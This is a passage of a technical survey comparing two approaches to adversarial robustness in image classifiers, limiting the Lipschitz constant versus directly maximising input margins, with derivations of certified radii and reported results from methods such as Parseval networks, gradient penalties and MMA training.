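# Limiting the Lipschitz constant versus maximising margins directly for adversarial robustness

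## Perturbations, margins and the Lipschitz constant

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Neural networks that classify images very accurately usually have very little of it. There are two main approaches to training networks to be more robust. One limits the Lipschitz constant, which is the maximum rate at which the network's output can change as its input changes. The other moves the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes, away from the training examples. Some methods do both in one loss function. Most of the argument between these approaches depends on a few definitions and one short inequality.

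### Perturbations and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. For every network and every image they tried, they found an altered copy that looked almost the same as the original but that the network misclassified.

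Testing a classifier with random noise does not reveal this weakness. In one of their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on pixels that run from 0 to 1) made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier was still right 51% of the time. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the field by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), Battista Biggio and colleagues had independently found the same weakness in support vector machines as well as neural networks.

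A test of robustness fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. The limit is needed because a large enough change can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the classifier would not be wrong to change its label. The two most common norms are ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, however many coordinates change.

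The sizes of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets cannot be compared directly, because each budget can allow changes that the other forbids. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 lets an attacker shift every value by two brightness steps out of 255. Doing so produces an ℓ2 change of about 111/255, roughly three times the ℓ2 budget of 36/255 that is common in work on provable robustness. But that ℓ2 budget lets an attacker shift one value by 36 steps if the others stay unchanged, which is eighteen times the shift the ℓ∞ budget allows.

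*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) converted the ℓ∞ radius 2/255 into the ℓ2 radius 36/255 by choosing the ℓ2 ball with roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball, using ε2 = √(d/π)·ε∞. (This gives 36/255 if d counts the 1,024 pixels; counting all 3,072 colour values would give about 63/255.) Equal volume does not guarantee that the balls contain the same perturbations. In two dimensions, a disc and a square of the same area mostly overlap, but *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that the shared fraction of the two balls goes to zero as the dimension grows, and for real image sizes it is already close to zero.

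The choice of norm can reverse a comparison between datasets. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, and reported the distance that 95% of images exceed. In ℓ2 it was 4.58 for CIFAR-10 and 4.06 for MNIST, so CIFAR-10 looks slightly better separated. In ℓ∞ the order reverses, with 0.392 for CIFAR-10 and 0.980 for MNIST. The optimal decision boundary also depends on the norm. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a construction in which the boundary that is optimal in ℓ∞ is closer to the data in ℓ2 than the ℓ2-optimal boundary is, by a factor on the order of the square root of the dimension.

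### Logit margin and input margin

A classifier gives each class a score, or logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. Standard training converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function and minimises cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the probability of the correct class rises. It uses unaltered data and no robustness term. Some methods first divide the logits by a number called the temperature, which sets how far the correct class's logit must lead the others before the loss levels off near zero.

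The logit margin, M(x), is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The input margin is the distance from a correctly classified input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. An attacker's perturbation must be at least that large to change the prediction.

Suppose the input is a single number x, there are two classes, and the gap between their scores is 100x. At x = 0.1 the logit margin is 10, which suggests high confidence, but the boundary is at x = 0, so the input margin is only 0.1. Now suppose the gap is x/2 and the input is x = 4. The input margin is now 4, but the logit margin is only 2 because the gap changes much more slowly with x.

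For a linear classifier, the score converts exactly to a distance from the boundary. If the score is f(x) = w·x + b, the ℓ2 distance is |f(x)|/‖w‖, the score's height divided by its steepness, as Guo and Zhang (2021) note in their survey, *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*. Deep networks have no such formula. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, the ℓ∞ distance can be written as a mixed-integer optimisation problem, but Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, rule out solving it during training because it would take too much computation. They also point out that cross-entropy is a stand-in for the logit margin, and that raising the logit margin need not raise the input margin when the scores vary rapidly near the boundary.

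In real networks, the margin can fall steeply over a short distance. Brau and colleagues mapped the logit margin around one CIFAR-10 image for a ResNet-56, a common image classifier. It fell from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, equivalent to changing a single colour value by 18 steps on the 0–255 scale. For a network whose Lipschitz constant was constrained to at most one, they could prove that the prediction on the same image would not change within a distance of about 0.24.

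### The Lipschitz constant and the product bound

A function f is L-Lipschitz if ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′. The global Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds, or equivalently the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. A local Lipschitz constant is the largest such ratio within a neighbourhood of one input. It cannot exceed the global constant and may be much smaller, since a network can be steep far from the data and nearly flat around it.

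Finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers, by a theorem in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), so in practice people work with upper bounds. The most popular bound takes the network apart. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and the most it can stretch any vector is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points. When one function feeds into another, their constants multiply, so for a plain stack of K such layers

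L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

Power iteration estimates each factor with little computation. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector converges to the direction the matrix stretches most.

Szegedy and colleagues computed such bounds for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, then a leading image classifier. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, but their product is about 790,000.

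Much of that may be slack. The product is calculated as if each layer's worst direction lined up with the next layer's, and it takes no account of which ReLUs can be active together. Huster and colleagues give the example of the absolute value |x|, whose slope is never steeper than 1. A network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with a first layer that sends x to the pair (x, −x) and a second that adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2, twice the true constant. The product doesn't reflect the fact that the two units are never on at the same time.

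### From a logit margin to a certified radius

A bound on steepness turns a logit margin into a robustness guarantee. The argument below is essentially the one in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018).

Let F(x) be the vector of scores and suppose F is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2. Let y be the correct class, j any rival, and δ a perturbation. Write a for the change that δ causes in the score of y, and b for the change in the score of j. These are two entries of the whole change in F, so

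a² + b² ≤ ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖² ≤ L²·‖δ‖².

The lead of y over j changes by a − b. The attacker wants a to be negative and b positive, and with a cap on a² + b² the most damaging choice splits the movement evenly: the correct score falls by L·‖δ‖/√2 and the rival's score rises by the same amount. The lead then shrinks by √2·L·‖δ‖, and no perturbation of that length can shrink it further. Every rival starts at least M(x) behind. None of them can catch up while √2·L·‖δ‖ is smaller than M(x), and so the prediction cannot change within

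certified radius = M(x) / (√2·L).

For a logit margin of 2 and L = 4, the radius is 2/(1.414 × 4), or about 0.35. A perturbation of length 0.35 can move the score vector by at most 1.4. In the worst case, the correct score falls by 0.99 and the rival score rises by 0.99, which reduces the margin from 2 to 0.02.

The factor √2 is specific to the ℓ2 norm. Brau and colleagues give the general version, in which the factor becomes 2 if one measures both inputs and scores in ℓ∞. Fazlyab and colleagues refine the formula by using a separate Lipschitz constant for the difference between each pair of scores. None of these constants exceeds √2·L, so the resulting radius is at least as large.

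Nothing in the derivation requires L to be the exact constant. Any upper bound will do, at the price of a smaller radius. An underestimate is dangerous, because it yields radii that an attacker may be able to break. A local constant also works, and usually gives a larger radius, provided that the perturbation stays inside the neighbourhood where the constant applies. This puts the quantities in order:

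M/(computed bound) ≤ M/(global constant) ≤ M/(local constant) ≤ input margin.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the size of each step on a small convolutional network without any Lipschitz control. The computed bound was about 40 times the global constant, which was 1.13 times the local one. A further factor of 1.82 separated the radius implied by the local constant from the smallest perturbation that the DeepFool attack could find. They estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they found, so the split is approximate. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median successful perturbation was 0.97. A tiny certificate on an ordinary network is therefore weak evidence that the network is fragile. Szegedy and colleagues had already noted that small Lipschitz bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that such examples exist.

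### Three measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy at budget ε is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation up to size ε. Nobody can compute true robust accuracy in general for networks of a useful size, so researchers compute a lower and an upper bound instead.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed on inputs that survived this one. A stronger attack lowers the figure and, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) puts it, tightens the bound. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at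 least ε. It is a lower bound, because an input without a large enough certificate may still be robust. The definition requires correctness because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, report both figures for BRONet-M, a network designed to have a small, known Lipschitz constant. BRONet-M's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 81.1%. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of several attack methods.

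| ℓ2 budget | Certified robust accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

True robust accuracy on those test images lies between the two columns, which differ by about 6 percentage points at the smallest budget and about 22 at the largest. The larger gap is enough to hide a real difference between two training methods.

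The same experiments show again that a perturbation budget can't be interpreted without its norm. For the larger BRONet-L, Lai and colleagues certified 42.5% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 108/255. Only 21.0% were still classified correctly under an ℓ∞ attack with a numerically much smaller budget of 8/255.

### Three ways to a larger radius

The certified radius is a fraction with the logit margin in the numerator and the Lipschitz constant in the denominator, so training can enlarge it by raising the margin or lowering the constant. Lipschitz regularisation adds a training penalty on the constant, or on a stand-in such as layer norms or gradients. A stricter version is the 1-Lipschitz network, which is built so that the constant never exceeds one. Training only for larger logit margins can fail because the network can simply multiply all its scores by ten, which also multiplies the constant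 by ten and leaves the decision boundary where it was. Lipschitz-margin losses guard against this by requiring a logit margin proportional to the constant times the perturbation budget.

Because the fraction is only a lower bound on the input margin, some methods instead estimate the distance from each training example to the boundary and increase that distance directly. Adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed to raise the loss, has a similar aim but doesn't compute any distance. This leaves open whether training should shrink the denominator, enlarge the numerator, or move the boundary itself.

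## The case for limiting the Lipschitz constant

The oldest proposal is to reduce the Lipschitz constant. After computing the layer norms of AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's Lipschitz bound during training. They did not test the idea, and they meant it to lower error on ordinary test images. Other researchers soon adopted it as a defence against adversarial examples.

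### Protection that does not depend on the attack

People who favour limiting the Lipschitz constant often start from the poor record of other defences. Brau and colleagues describe how defences repeatedly withstand the known attacks and then fail against a stronger or better-tuned one. Adversarial training carries a similar risk, because it trains on the worst perturbation that a particular attack can find, and a worse one may exist. A Lipschitz bound limits how much any perturbation of a given length can change the scores, however the attacker finds it. Training needs no attack, and computing a certificate takes one pass through the network.

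Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, put the argument in terms of the loss. Suppose that the network's Lipschitz constant is L, and that the loss changes by at most c for each unit of change in the scores. A perturbation of length ε moves the scores by at most L·ε, so it raises the loss by at most c·L·ε. Averaged over the data, this gives

adversarial loss ≤ clean loss + c·L·ε,

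where the adversarial loss is the average loss when every input receives its worst perturbation. For cross-entropy in the ℓ2 norm, c is at most √2. At a budget of 36/255, a network with L = 1 can lose at most 0.2 to an attacker. With AlexNet's bound of about 790,000 the same term is about 158,000, which rules out nothing. The inequality splits robust training into two jobs: get the clean loss low, and keep L small.

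A small Lipschitz constant need not make a function too smooth to fit the training data. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) treats the labels as a function defined only on the training images, with an output of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and calculates how steep that function is. For CIFAR-10 its Lipschitz constant is 0.364, which means that the two closest training images with different labels are about 2.75 apart in ℓ2. A classical extension theorem guarantees that some function on the whole input space matches every training label and is no steeper than that. The ordinary network trained in the paper had a measured steepness of 13.70, nearly forty times as much. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a given architecture can represent the smooth function, or that the function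 would classify new images correctly.

A second argument concerns new images. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) studies networks that minimise the training loss plus a multiple of the Lipschitz constant. It proves that the solutions converge to the solution of a limiting problem as the training set grows, at a rate that does not depend on the number of layers. But the rate slows as the number of input dimensions rises, so the theorem gives little practical assurance for images with thousands of values.

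### Penalties on the weights

The product bound suggests a direct method, which is to make every factor small. One version, which Yuichi Yoshida and Takeru Miyato proposed in 2017, adds the squared spectral norms of the layers to the loss. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the objective as

task loss + (μ/2) · (‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² + … + ‖W_K‖²),

where μ sets the strength of the penalty and power iteration estimates each norm. This pushes the norms down without fixing where they end up. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 to stabilise the training of image generators, replaces each matrix W with W/‖W‖, so that the layer's norm is one.

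Both methods act only through the largest singular value of each matrix. Cisse and colleagues wanted all the singular values to be close to one. For a square weight matrix, their penalty is

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

which is zero only when W is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Driving the penalty all the way to zero after every training step would take too long. They therefore take one step on it after each ordinary update:

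W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The step changes each singular value from σ to (1 + β)σ − βσ³. With β = 0.1, a singular value of 1.2 falls to 1.147 and one of 0.8 rises to 0.829. The step moves values towards 1 from above and below, but the next update on the classification loss may move them away again.

Scaling each row of W to length one doesn't keep the spectral norm at one unless the rows are also orthogonal, because rows that point the same way reinforce each other. For example, a matrix with 100 identical rows of length one has a spectral norm of 10.

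Parseval networks make two further changes, one to convolutional layers and one to residual blocks. A convolutional layer uses each input value several times. In one dimension, a filter of width 2k + 1 uses each value up to 2k + 1 times, so Cisse and colleagues divide the layer's output by √(2k + 1). A residual block adds its input to its output. If both paths have a Lipschitz constant of one, the sum can have a constant of two, and a stack of 30 such blocks could reach 2³⁰, or about a billion. Parseval networks instead average the two paths with weights that sum to one, which keeps the constant at one.

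Cisse and colleagues reported that their networks matched the best clean accuracy of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and a dataset of photographed house numbers. The networks were also more robust to adversarial examples than ordinary networks of the same design. Combining their method with adversarial examples in the training data gave more robustness than either method alone.

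Parseval training does not strictly bound the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues are right that a few steps per update only bring the weight matrices close to orthogonal, although Luo and colleagues describe the penalty as ensuring that each norm is at most one. The last layer has no orthogonality constraint, only ordinary weight decay, which discourages large weights.

The product bound can also be wrong when a network uses batch normalisation, as many do. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs, which has the same effect as multiplying its weight matrix by a diagonal matrix, so a layer whose weights have norm one can still stretch its input. Finlay and colleagues listed four methods that rely on the product bound, including Parseval networks and spectral normalisation, and found that only one implementation, by Henry Gouk and colleagues, took this rescaling into account.

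### Penalties on gradients

Another way to limit steepness is to penalise large gradients during training. If a function has a single output, its Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm its gradient reaches anywhere in the input space, so the penalty acts on steepness directly and avoids the slack in the product bound. However, training can measure the gradient only at particular points, usually the training images.

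For a classifier with many scores, the gradient generalises to the Jacobian, a matrix that holds the derivative of every score with respect to every input value. Its spectral norm at x is the most that the scores can change, per unit of distance, for a tiny step away from x. Cisse and colleagues trace the penalising of Jacobians to "double backpropagation", which Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun published in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data. Transformers have no product bound because their standard attention layers have no finite global Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues describe a recent variant for transformers by Yudin and colleagues (2025), which penalises a stand-in for the Jacobian norm of the softmax inside each attention layer to lower the layer's local Lipschitz constant.

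In 2017 Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko worked with the steepness of the gap between two scores, not of the scores themselves. Their robustness guarantee divides each gap by the largest norm of ∇F_i − ∇F_j, where F_i and F_j are the two scores. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty averages

‖∇F_i(x) − ∇F_j(x)‖²

over the training points and all pairs of classes.

Bounding the slope of the gap between two scores can give a much larger certified radius than bounding the steepness of the whole score vector. If a classifier with a one-dimensional input x has scores 100x and 99x + 1, both scores are steep, but the gap between them is x − 1, which has a slope of only one. At x = 4 the logit margin is 3, so a bound on the slope of the gap gives a certified radius of 3, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary at x = 1. A bound based on the steepness of the whole score vector gives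 a radius of about 0.015.

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi chose a cheaper target, the gradient of the loss. Because the loss is a single number, its gradient has only as many entries as the image. Their full objective is

average loss + ε · average ‖∇loss‖ + μ · largest ‖∇loss‖.

The middle term is closely related to adversarial training. If an attacker takes a small step of length ε in the direction of the gradient, the loss rises by ε·‖∇loss‖, apart from terms of order ε². Training on images perturbed in this way is therefore nearly the same as penalising the average gradient norm. The last term is the Lipschitz penalty, which in practice uses the largest gradient norm in the current batch of training images.

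For a softmax classifier, the gradient of the loss is the Jacobian of the logits multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. A penalty on this gradient therefore restrains the logits in only one direction. The penalty also fades as the network becomes confident in the correct label, because the difference is then close to zero. As a result, the penalty can be almost zero around an image even when the logits there are very steep.

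### Layers that cannot exceed the limit

A penalty on the Lipschitz constant may fail to enforce the limit, because training must also reduce the classification loss. Layers can instead be built so that they always satisfy the limit. Gradient descent adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer multiplies its input by W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a fixed formula that turns any matrix into one with a spectral norm of at most one. The simplest choice of Φ divides θ by its spectral norm, as in spectral normalisation.

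Many other choices produce orthogonal matrices. One starts from A = θ − θᵀ, which changes sign when transposed, and uses the matrix exponential

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + ….

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, A contains a single free number and exp(A) is a rotation by that angle, so training can change the angle but can't make the layer stretch its input. The Cayley transform, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, also gives an orthogonal matrix, using a matrix inverse instead of an infinite series. The BRONet models use a reflection, W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ. "Almost orthogonal" layers rescale the columns of θ just enough to guarantee a norm of at most one, and the other singular values can be smaller.

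Orthogonalising a convolution's filter as if it were an ordinary matrix does not make the whole layer orthogonal. One solution is to use a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. The layer can then apply Φ to each of those matrices, but it needs a Fourier transform and its inverse every time it runs, including after training.

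Another option is to change the optimiser instead of the layers. The weights start orthogonal. At each step, the optimiser keeps only the part of the gradient tangent to the set of orthogonal matrices, uses it to update the weights, and maps the result back onto the set. Brau and colleagues know of no such procedure for convolutional filters. LipNeXt, a 2026 design, avoids the problem by shifting parts of the image representation sideways and mixing channels with orthogonal matrices, which together do much of what a convolution does.

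The product bound implies that a network of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most one, however deep it is. Most of the extra computation is in training, which has to compute Φ and its derivatives in every layer at every step. With many designs, you can store the final weights after training, and the network then runs as fast as an ordinary one. The restriction also limits which functions a ReLU network can represent, which led to activation functions such as GroupSort.

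### Which methods bound the constant

The methods differ in what they establish about inputs that nobody trained on.

| Method | What training controls | Effect on the global Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm penalty | Largest singular value of each layer | Lowers an upper bound, with no fixed limit |
| Parseval penalty | All singular values of the hidden layers | Keeps the hidden layers' bound near one, without a guarantee |
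| Spectral normalisation | Largest singular value, rescaled to one | Bounds it, if the norm estimates are accurate and no other layer stretches its input |
| Jacobian, cross-Lipschitz and loss-gradient penalties | Steepness at the training points | No bound |
| 1-Lipschitz layers | Every weight matrix, by construction | At most one |

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so if it stops early, dividing by the estimate leaves the layer's Lipschitz constant slightly above the intended limit. For the penalties in the first two rows, one can still compute a valid upper bound after training, and that bound is smaller than it would be without the penalty.

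The uncertainty is much larger for gradient penalties. On the networks that Finlay and colleagues trained, the product bound was between 10¹² and 10²³, while the largest Jacobian norm found on any test image was 13.70. The true global constants lie in between. Finlay and colleagues considered the measured values accurate enough for their purposes, but in their paper on generalisation from the same year they warned that the largest gradient over the training data "can be a gross underestimate", because the maximum should run over the whole input space. Later sections of the argument depend on this distinction between measured and global maxima, since an attacker can move to points where training never measured the gradient.

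### The 2018 experiments on the regularised loss

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi tested their penalty on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three types of network. The most powerful was a 34-layer ResNeXt, a residual network whose blocks split into parallel branches. They set μ to 0.1 and made the adversarial training examples with an ℓ2 perturbation of only 0.01. They did not tune either value. Some of their networks also had an extra layer before the softmax that used the tanh function to squash very large logits.

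They attacked every network in seven ways. The strongest ℓ2 attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever the perturbation exceeds the budget. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the ResNeXt under that attack. The "steepness" column is the largest Jacobian norm on the test images, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The median distance is the perturbation size at which half the test images are misclassified.

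| Training | Steepness | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Empirical robust accuracy, ε = 1.5 | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.70 | 95.9% | 46.0% | 0% | 0.09 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 3.22 | 95.7% | 80.9% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Adversarial training | 5.22 | 96.4% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| Tanh layer | 5.87 | 96.0% | 76.0% | 12.3% | 0.34 |
| Penalty and tanh layer | 0.96 | 95.8% | 80.4% | 21.6% | 0.33 |
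| Adversarial training and tanh layer | 2.40 | 96.2% | 87.3% | 12.8% | 0.61 |
| All three | 1.32 | 95.9% | 87.9% | 21.4% | 0.56 |

Finlay and colleagues emphasised the drop in steepness from 13.70 to 1.32, but that took all three changes together. The second row is a cleaner test of the Lipschitz view because it shows the effect of the penalty alone. The penalty needs no adversarial examples, yet it cut the measured steepness by a factor of four and raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 46% to 81%, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

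The rest of the table is less favourable. At a budget of 1.5, the network trained with the penalty alone classified no images correctly, the same as with standard training. Steepness also predicts the ranking poorly. Adversarial training produced a steeper network than the penalty did, but a larger median distance. Adding the penalty to the tanh layer cut steepness by a factor of six without changing the median distance, although it improved robust accuracy at the larger budget. All the tanh rows may overstate robustness, because a squashing layer shrinks the gradients that this attack follows.

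These results come from attacks that were standard in 2018. They support the modest claim that lowering gradients around the data helps against small perturbations, but they do not show that the measured Lipschitz constant determines robustness.

### A logit margin of 10.2 against one of 0.34

Building a Lipschitz limit into a network bounds how fast its outputs can change, even between the data points. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet-56 lost its logit margin of 10.2 within a distance of about 0.07, an average fall of roughly 146 per unit. In a 1-Lipschitz network the margin can fall by at most √2, or about 1.41, per unit, so the second network's certified radius of 0.24 corresponds to a logit margin of only 0.34. That radius is more than three times the distance at which the ResNet-56 lost its margin, although the 1-Lipschitz network's margin is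 only a thirtieth as large.

If anything, the comparison understates the difference for this image, because 0.24 is a guaranteed minimum, while 0.07 is a distance at which the ResNet's prediction changed. But Brau and colleagues used this one image as an illustration, and the comparison doesn't show how many test images each network classifies correctly.

They also attach a condition. A 1-Lipschitz network whose training ignores the logit margin may produce certificates that are valid but close to zero.

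### Convex training for shallow networks

Everything so far relies on gradient descent, which may settle on a poor compromise between fitting the data and staying smooth. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, tackle this for networks with one hidden layer. Their objective is

½ · (squared error) + β · ρ,

where √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. They don't get the bound by multiplying layer norms. It comes from a semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation problem that takes both layers into account at once and usually gives a tighter bound.

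The full problem is not convex, so a solver can get stuck. Yin and Lesage-Landry make it convex by starting from a trained network, freezing its output-layer weights, and requiring each hidden unit to stay on or off for the same training examples as before. Each ReLU then acts as a known linear function on the training data, and a solver can find the best remaining weights exactly. The method alternates between this step and recomputing the Lipschitz bound for the new weights. The starting network always satisfies the constraints, so the objective never gets worse.

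They tested the method on five regression datasets, using 100 hidden units. The baseline was ADMM, an earlier algorithm for the same objective that is not guaranteed to converge. Starting from ADMM's solutions, their method lowered the objective by an average of 3.7% to 7.5%, depending on the dataset. When they kept a random half of the activation patterns instead of all of them, the result was worse than the baseline on every dataset, and the objective roughly doubled on two.

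The gains in robustness were less consistent. On one dataset, Yin and Lesage-Landry's networks had the lowest median error at attack budgets of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, whichever network they started from. On other datasets, this held only for some starting networks. So a better solution to the Lipschitz-regularised problem did not always mean a more robust network. Most of the dispute concerns deep classifiers, but the method has so far been applied to regression, which has no decision boundary, and extending it to deep networks remains future work.

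## The case for maximising the input margin directly

The input margin alone determines how large a perturbation a correct prediction can withstand, however steeply the scores change elsewhere. People who favour maximising it therefore want training to move the decision boundary away from the data without otherwise constraining the network.

This aim can differ a lot from limiting the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the input is a single number x, and the gap between two class scores is 1000x when x is between −0.01 and 0.01, −10 below that range, and 10 above it. If the training inputs are at −4 and 4, each has an input margin of 4, and no classifier could do better for both. But the gap's Lipschitz constant is 1000, which gives a certified radius of only 10/1000 = 0.01. A Lipschitz penalty would flatten this function without making it more robust.

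In *MMA Training* (2018), Ding, Sharma and colleagues criticise Lipschitz methods on two grounds. They argue that a penalty applied only at the training points is often too local, because the network may be much steeper a short distance away, and that a limit over the whole input space is often so strong that it harms accuracy. The first criticism fits the results of Finlay and colleagues, whose gradient penalty helped against small perturbations but not large ones. The second is harder to judge, because a function with a small Lipschitz constant can fit every CIFAR-10 training label, so any loss of accuracy must come from the architecture, the training or the behaviour on new images. Ding and colleagues compared their method only with other kinds of adversarial training, so their experiments don't test either criticism.

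The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate the distance to the boundary.

### Straight-line estimates

The cheapest estimate treats the network as linear around the input. For the correct class y and a rival class j, it is

estimated distance = (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / ‖∇F_y(x) − ∇F_j(x)‖,

and the smallest value over all rivals is the estimated input margin. For an ℓ2 budget, the norm in the denominator is also ℓ2. For an ℓ∞ budget it is the sum of absolute values, because an attacker who can shift every coordinate by the same amount can make use of every entry of the gradient.

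In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues proposed a training loss that is based on this kind of estimate and works with any architecture. The estimate has the same form as the certified radius from the first section, but it divides by the slope at a single point instead of a bound on the slope over a region, so it can be larger than the true distance. Suppose the gap between the two scores at distance δ from the input is 2 − δ − δ². At the input, the gap is 2 and falls at a rate of 1, so the estimated distance is 2, but the gap reaches zero at δ = 1.

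Training can also raise the estimate by flattening the network right at the training point, which may not move the boundary. Ding and colleagues consider such estimates too local, for the same reason as Lipschitz penalties at the data points, and write that such methods had not achieved strong robustness. Training on the estimate also takes a lot of computation, because its denominator is already a gradient and gradient descent therefore needs second derivatives.

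### Larger linear regions

For ReLU networks the straight-line formula is sometimes exact. As long as the same ReLUs stay on, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so the input space divides into regions, each with its own linear function. Suppose the nearest edge of the region around x is 0.3 away. If the formula gives a distance of 0.2 to the decision boundary, that is the exact input margin. If it gives 0.5, the network may switch to a different linear function before the boundary, and one can conclude only that the margin is at least 0.3.

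In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) added a training term that enlarges both the network's linear regions and the distance to the decision boundary. After training, they could compute the exact smallest adversarial perturbation for a fraction of the test points, even in large networks. Separate certification methods could also prove more robustness for these networks, with the greatest improvement coming from a combinatorial solver.

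The approach applies only to ReLU networks, and Ding and colleagues add that it had so far improved robustness only to small perturbations. That is plausible, because a region that covers the whole perturbation budget makes the network linear there, which restricts it more when the budget is large.

### Max-Margin Adversarial training

Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training uses an attack to find the boundary. For a correctly classified input x, let δ* be the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction. At x + δ* the logit margin is zero. If a small update to the weights raises the logit margin there, the network classifies that point correctly, and an attacker has to go farther. The gain is approximately

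increase in input margin ≈ (increase in logit margin at x + δ*) / (slope of the logit margin at x + δ*).

If the logit margin falls by 2 per unit of distance near the boundary, and an update raises it by 0.1 at the old boundary point, the boundary moves about 0.05 farther from the input.

Ding and colleagues' main theorem shows that if the loss is the negative of the logit margin, gradient descent on the loss at x + δ*, with a suitable step size, increases the input margin of x. If the loss and the norm are smooth and δ* is unique, the gradient of the input margin is a scalar multiple of the gradient of that loss. ReLU networks are not smooth, and for them the theorem guarantees only that some direction of change in the weights lowers the loss at x + δ* and increases the margin. Both versions apply to a single example, whereas a training step combines many.

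With d(x) for the input margin, the full objective is to minimise

(sum over correct examples of max(0, d_max − d(x))) + β · (sum over misclassified examples of the ordinary loss).

The first term stops rewarding a margin once it reaches d_max. A misclassified example has no margin to enlarge, so it contributes an ordinary classification loss, weighted by β. In practice, each training step works as follows:

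1. Separate the examples that the network classifies correctly from those that it misclassifies.
2. For each correct example, run projected gradient descent with a budget equal to the margin found for that example in the previous epoch.
3. Search along the direction of the resulting perturbation, by repeated halving, for the point where the prediction changes. The distance to that point is the new margin estimate.
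4. If the estimate is below d_max, train on the boundary point with a weight of 2/3. Train on the original input with a weight of 1/3 in either case.
5. Train on the misclassified examples in the ordinary way.

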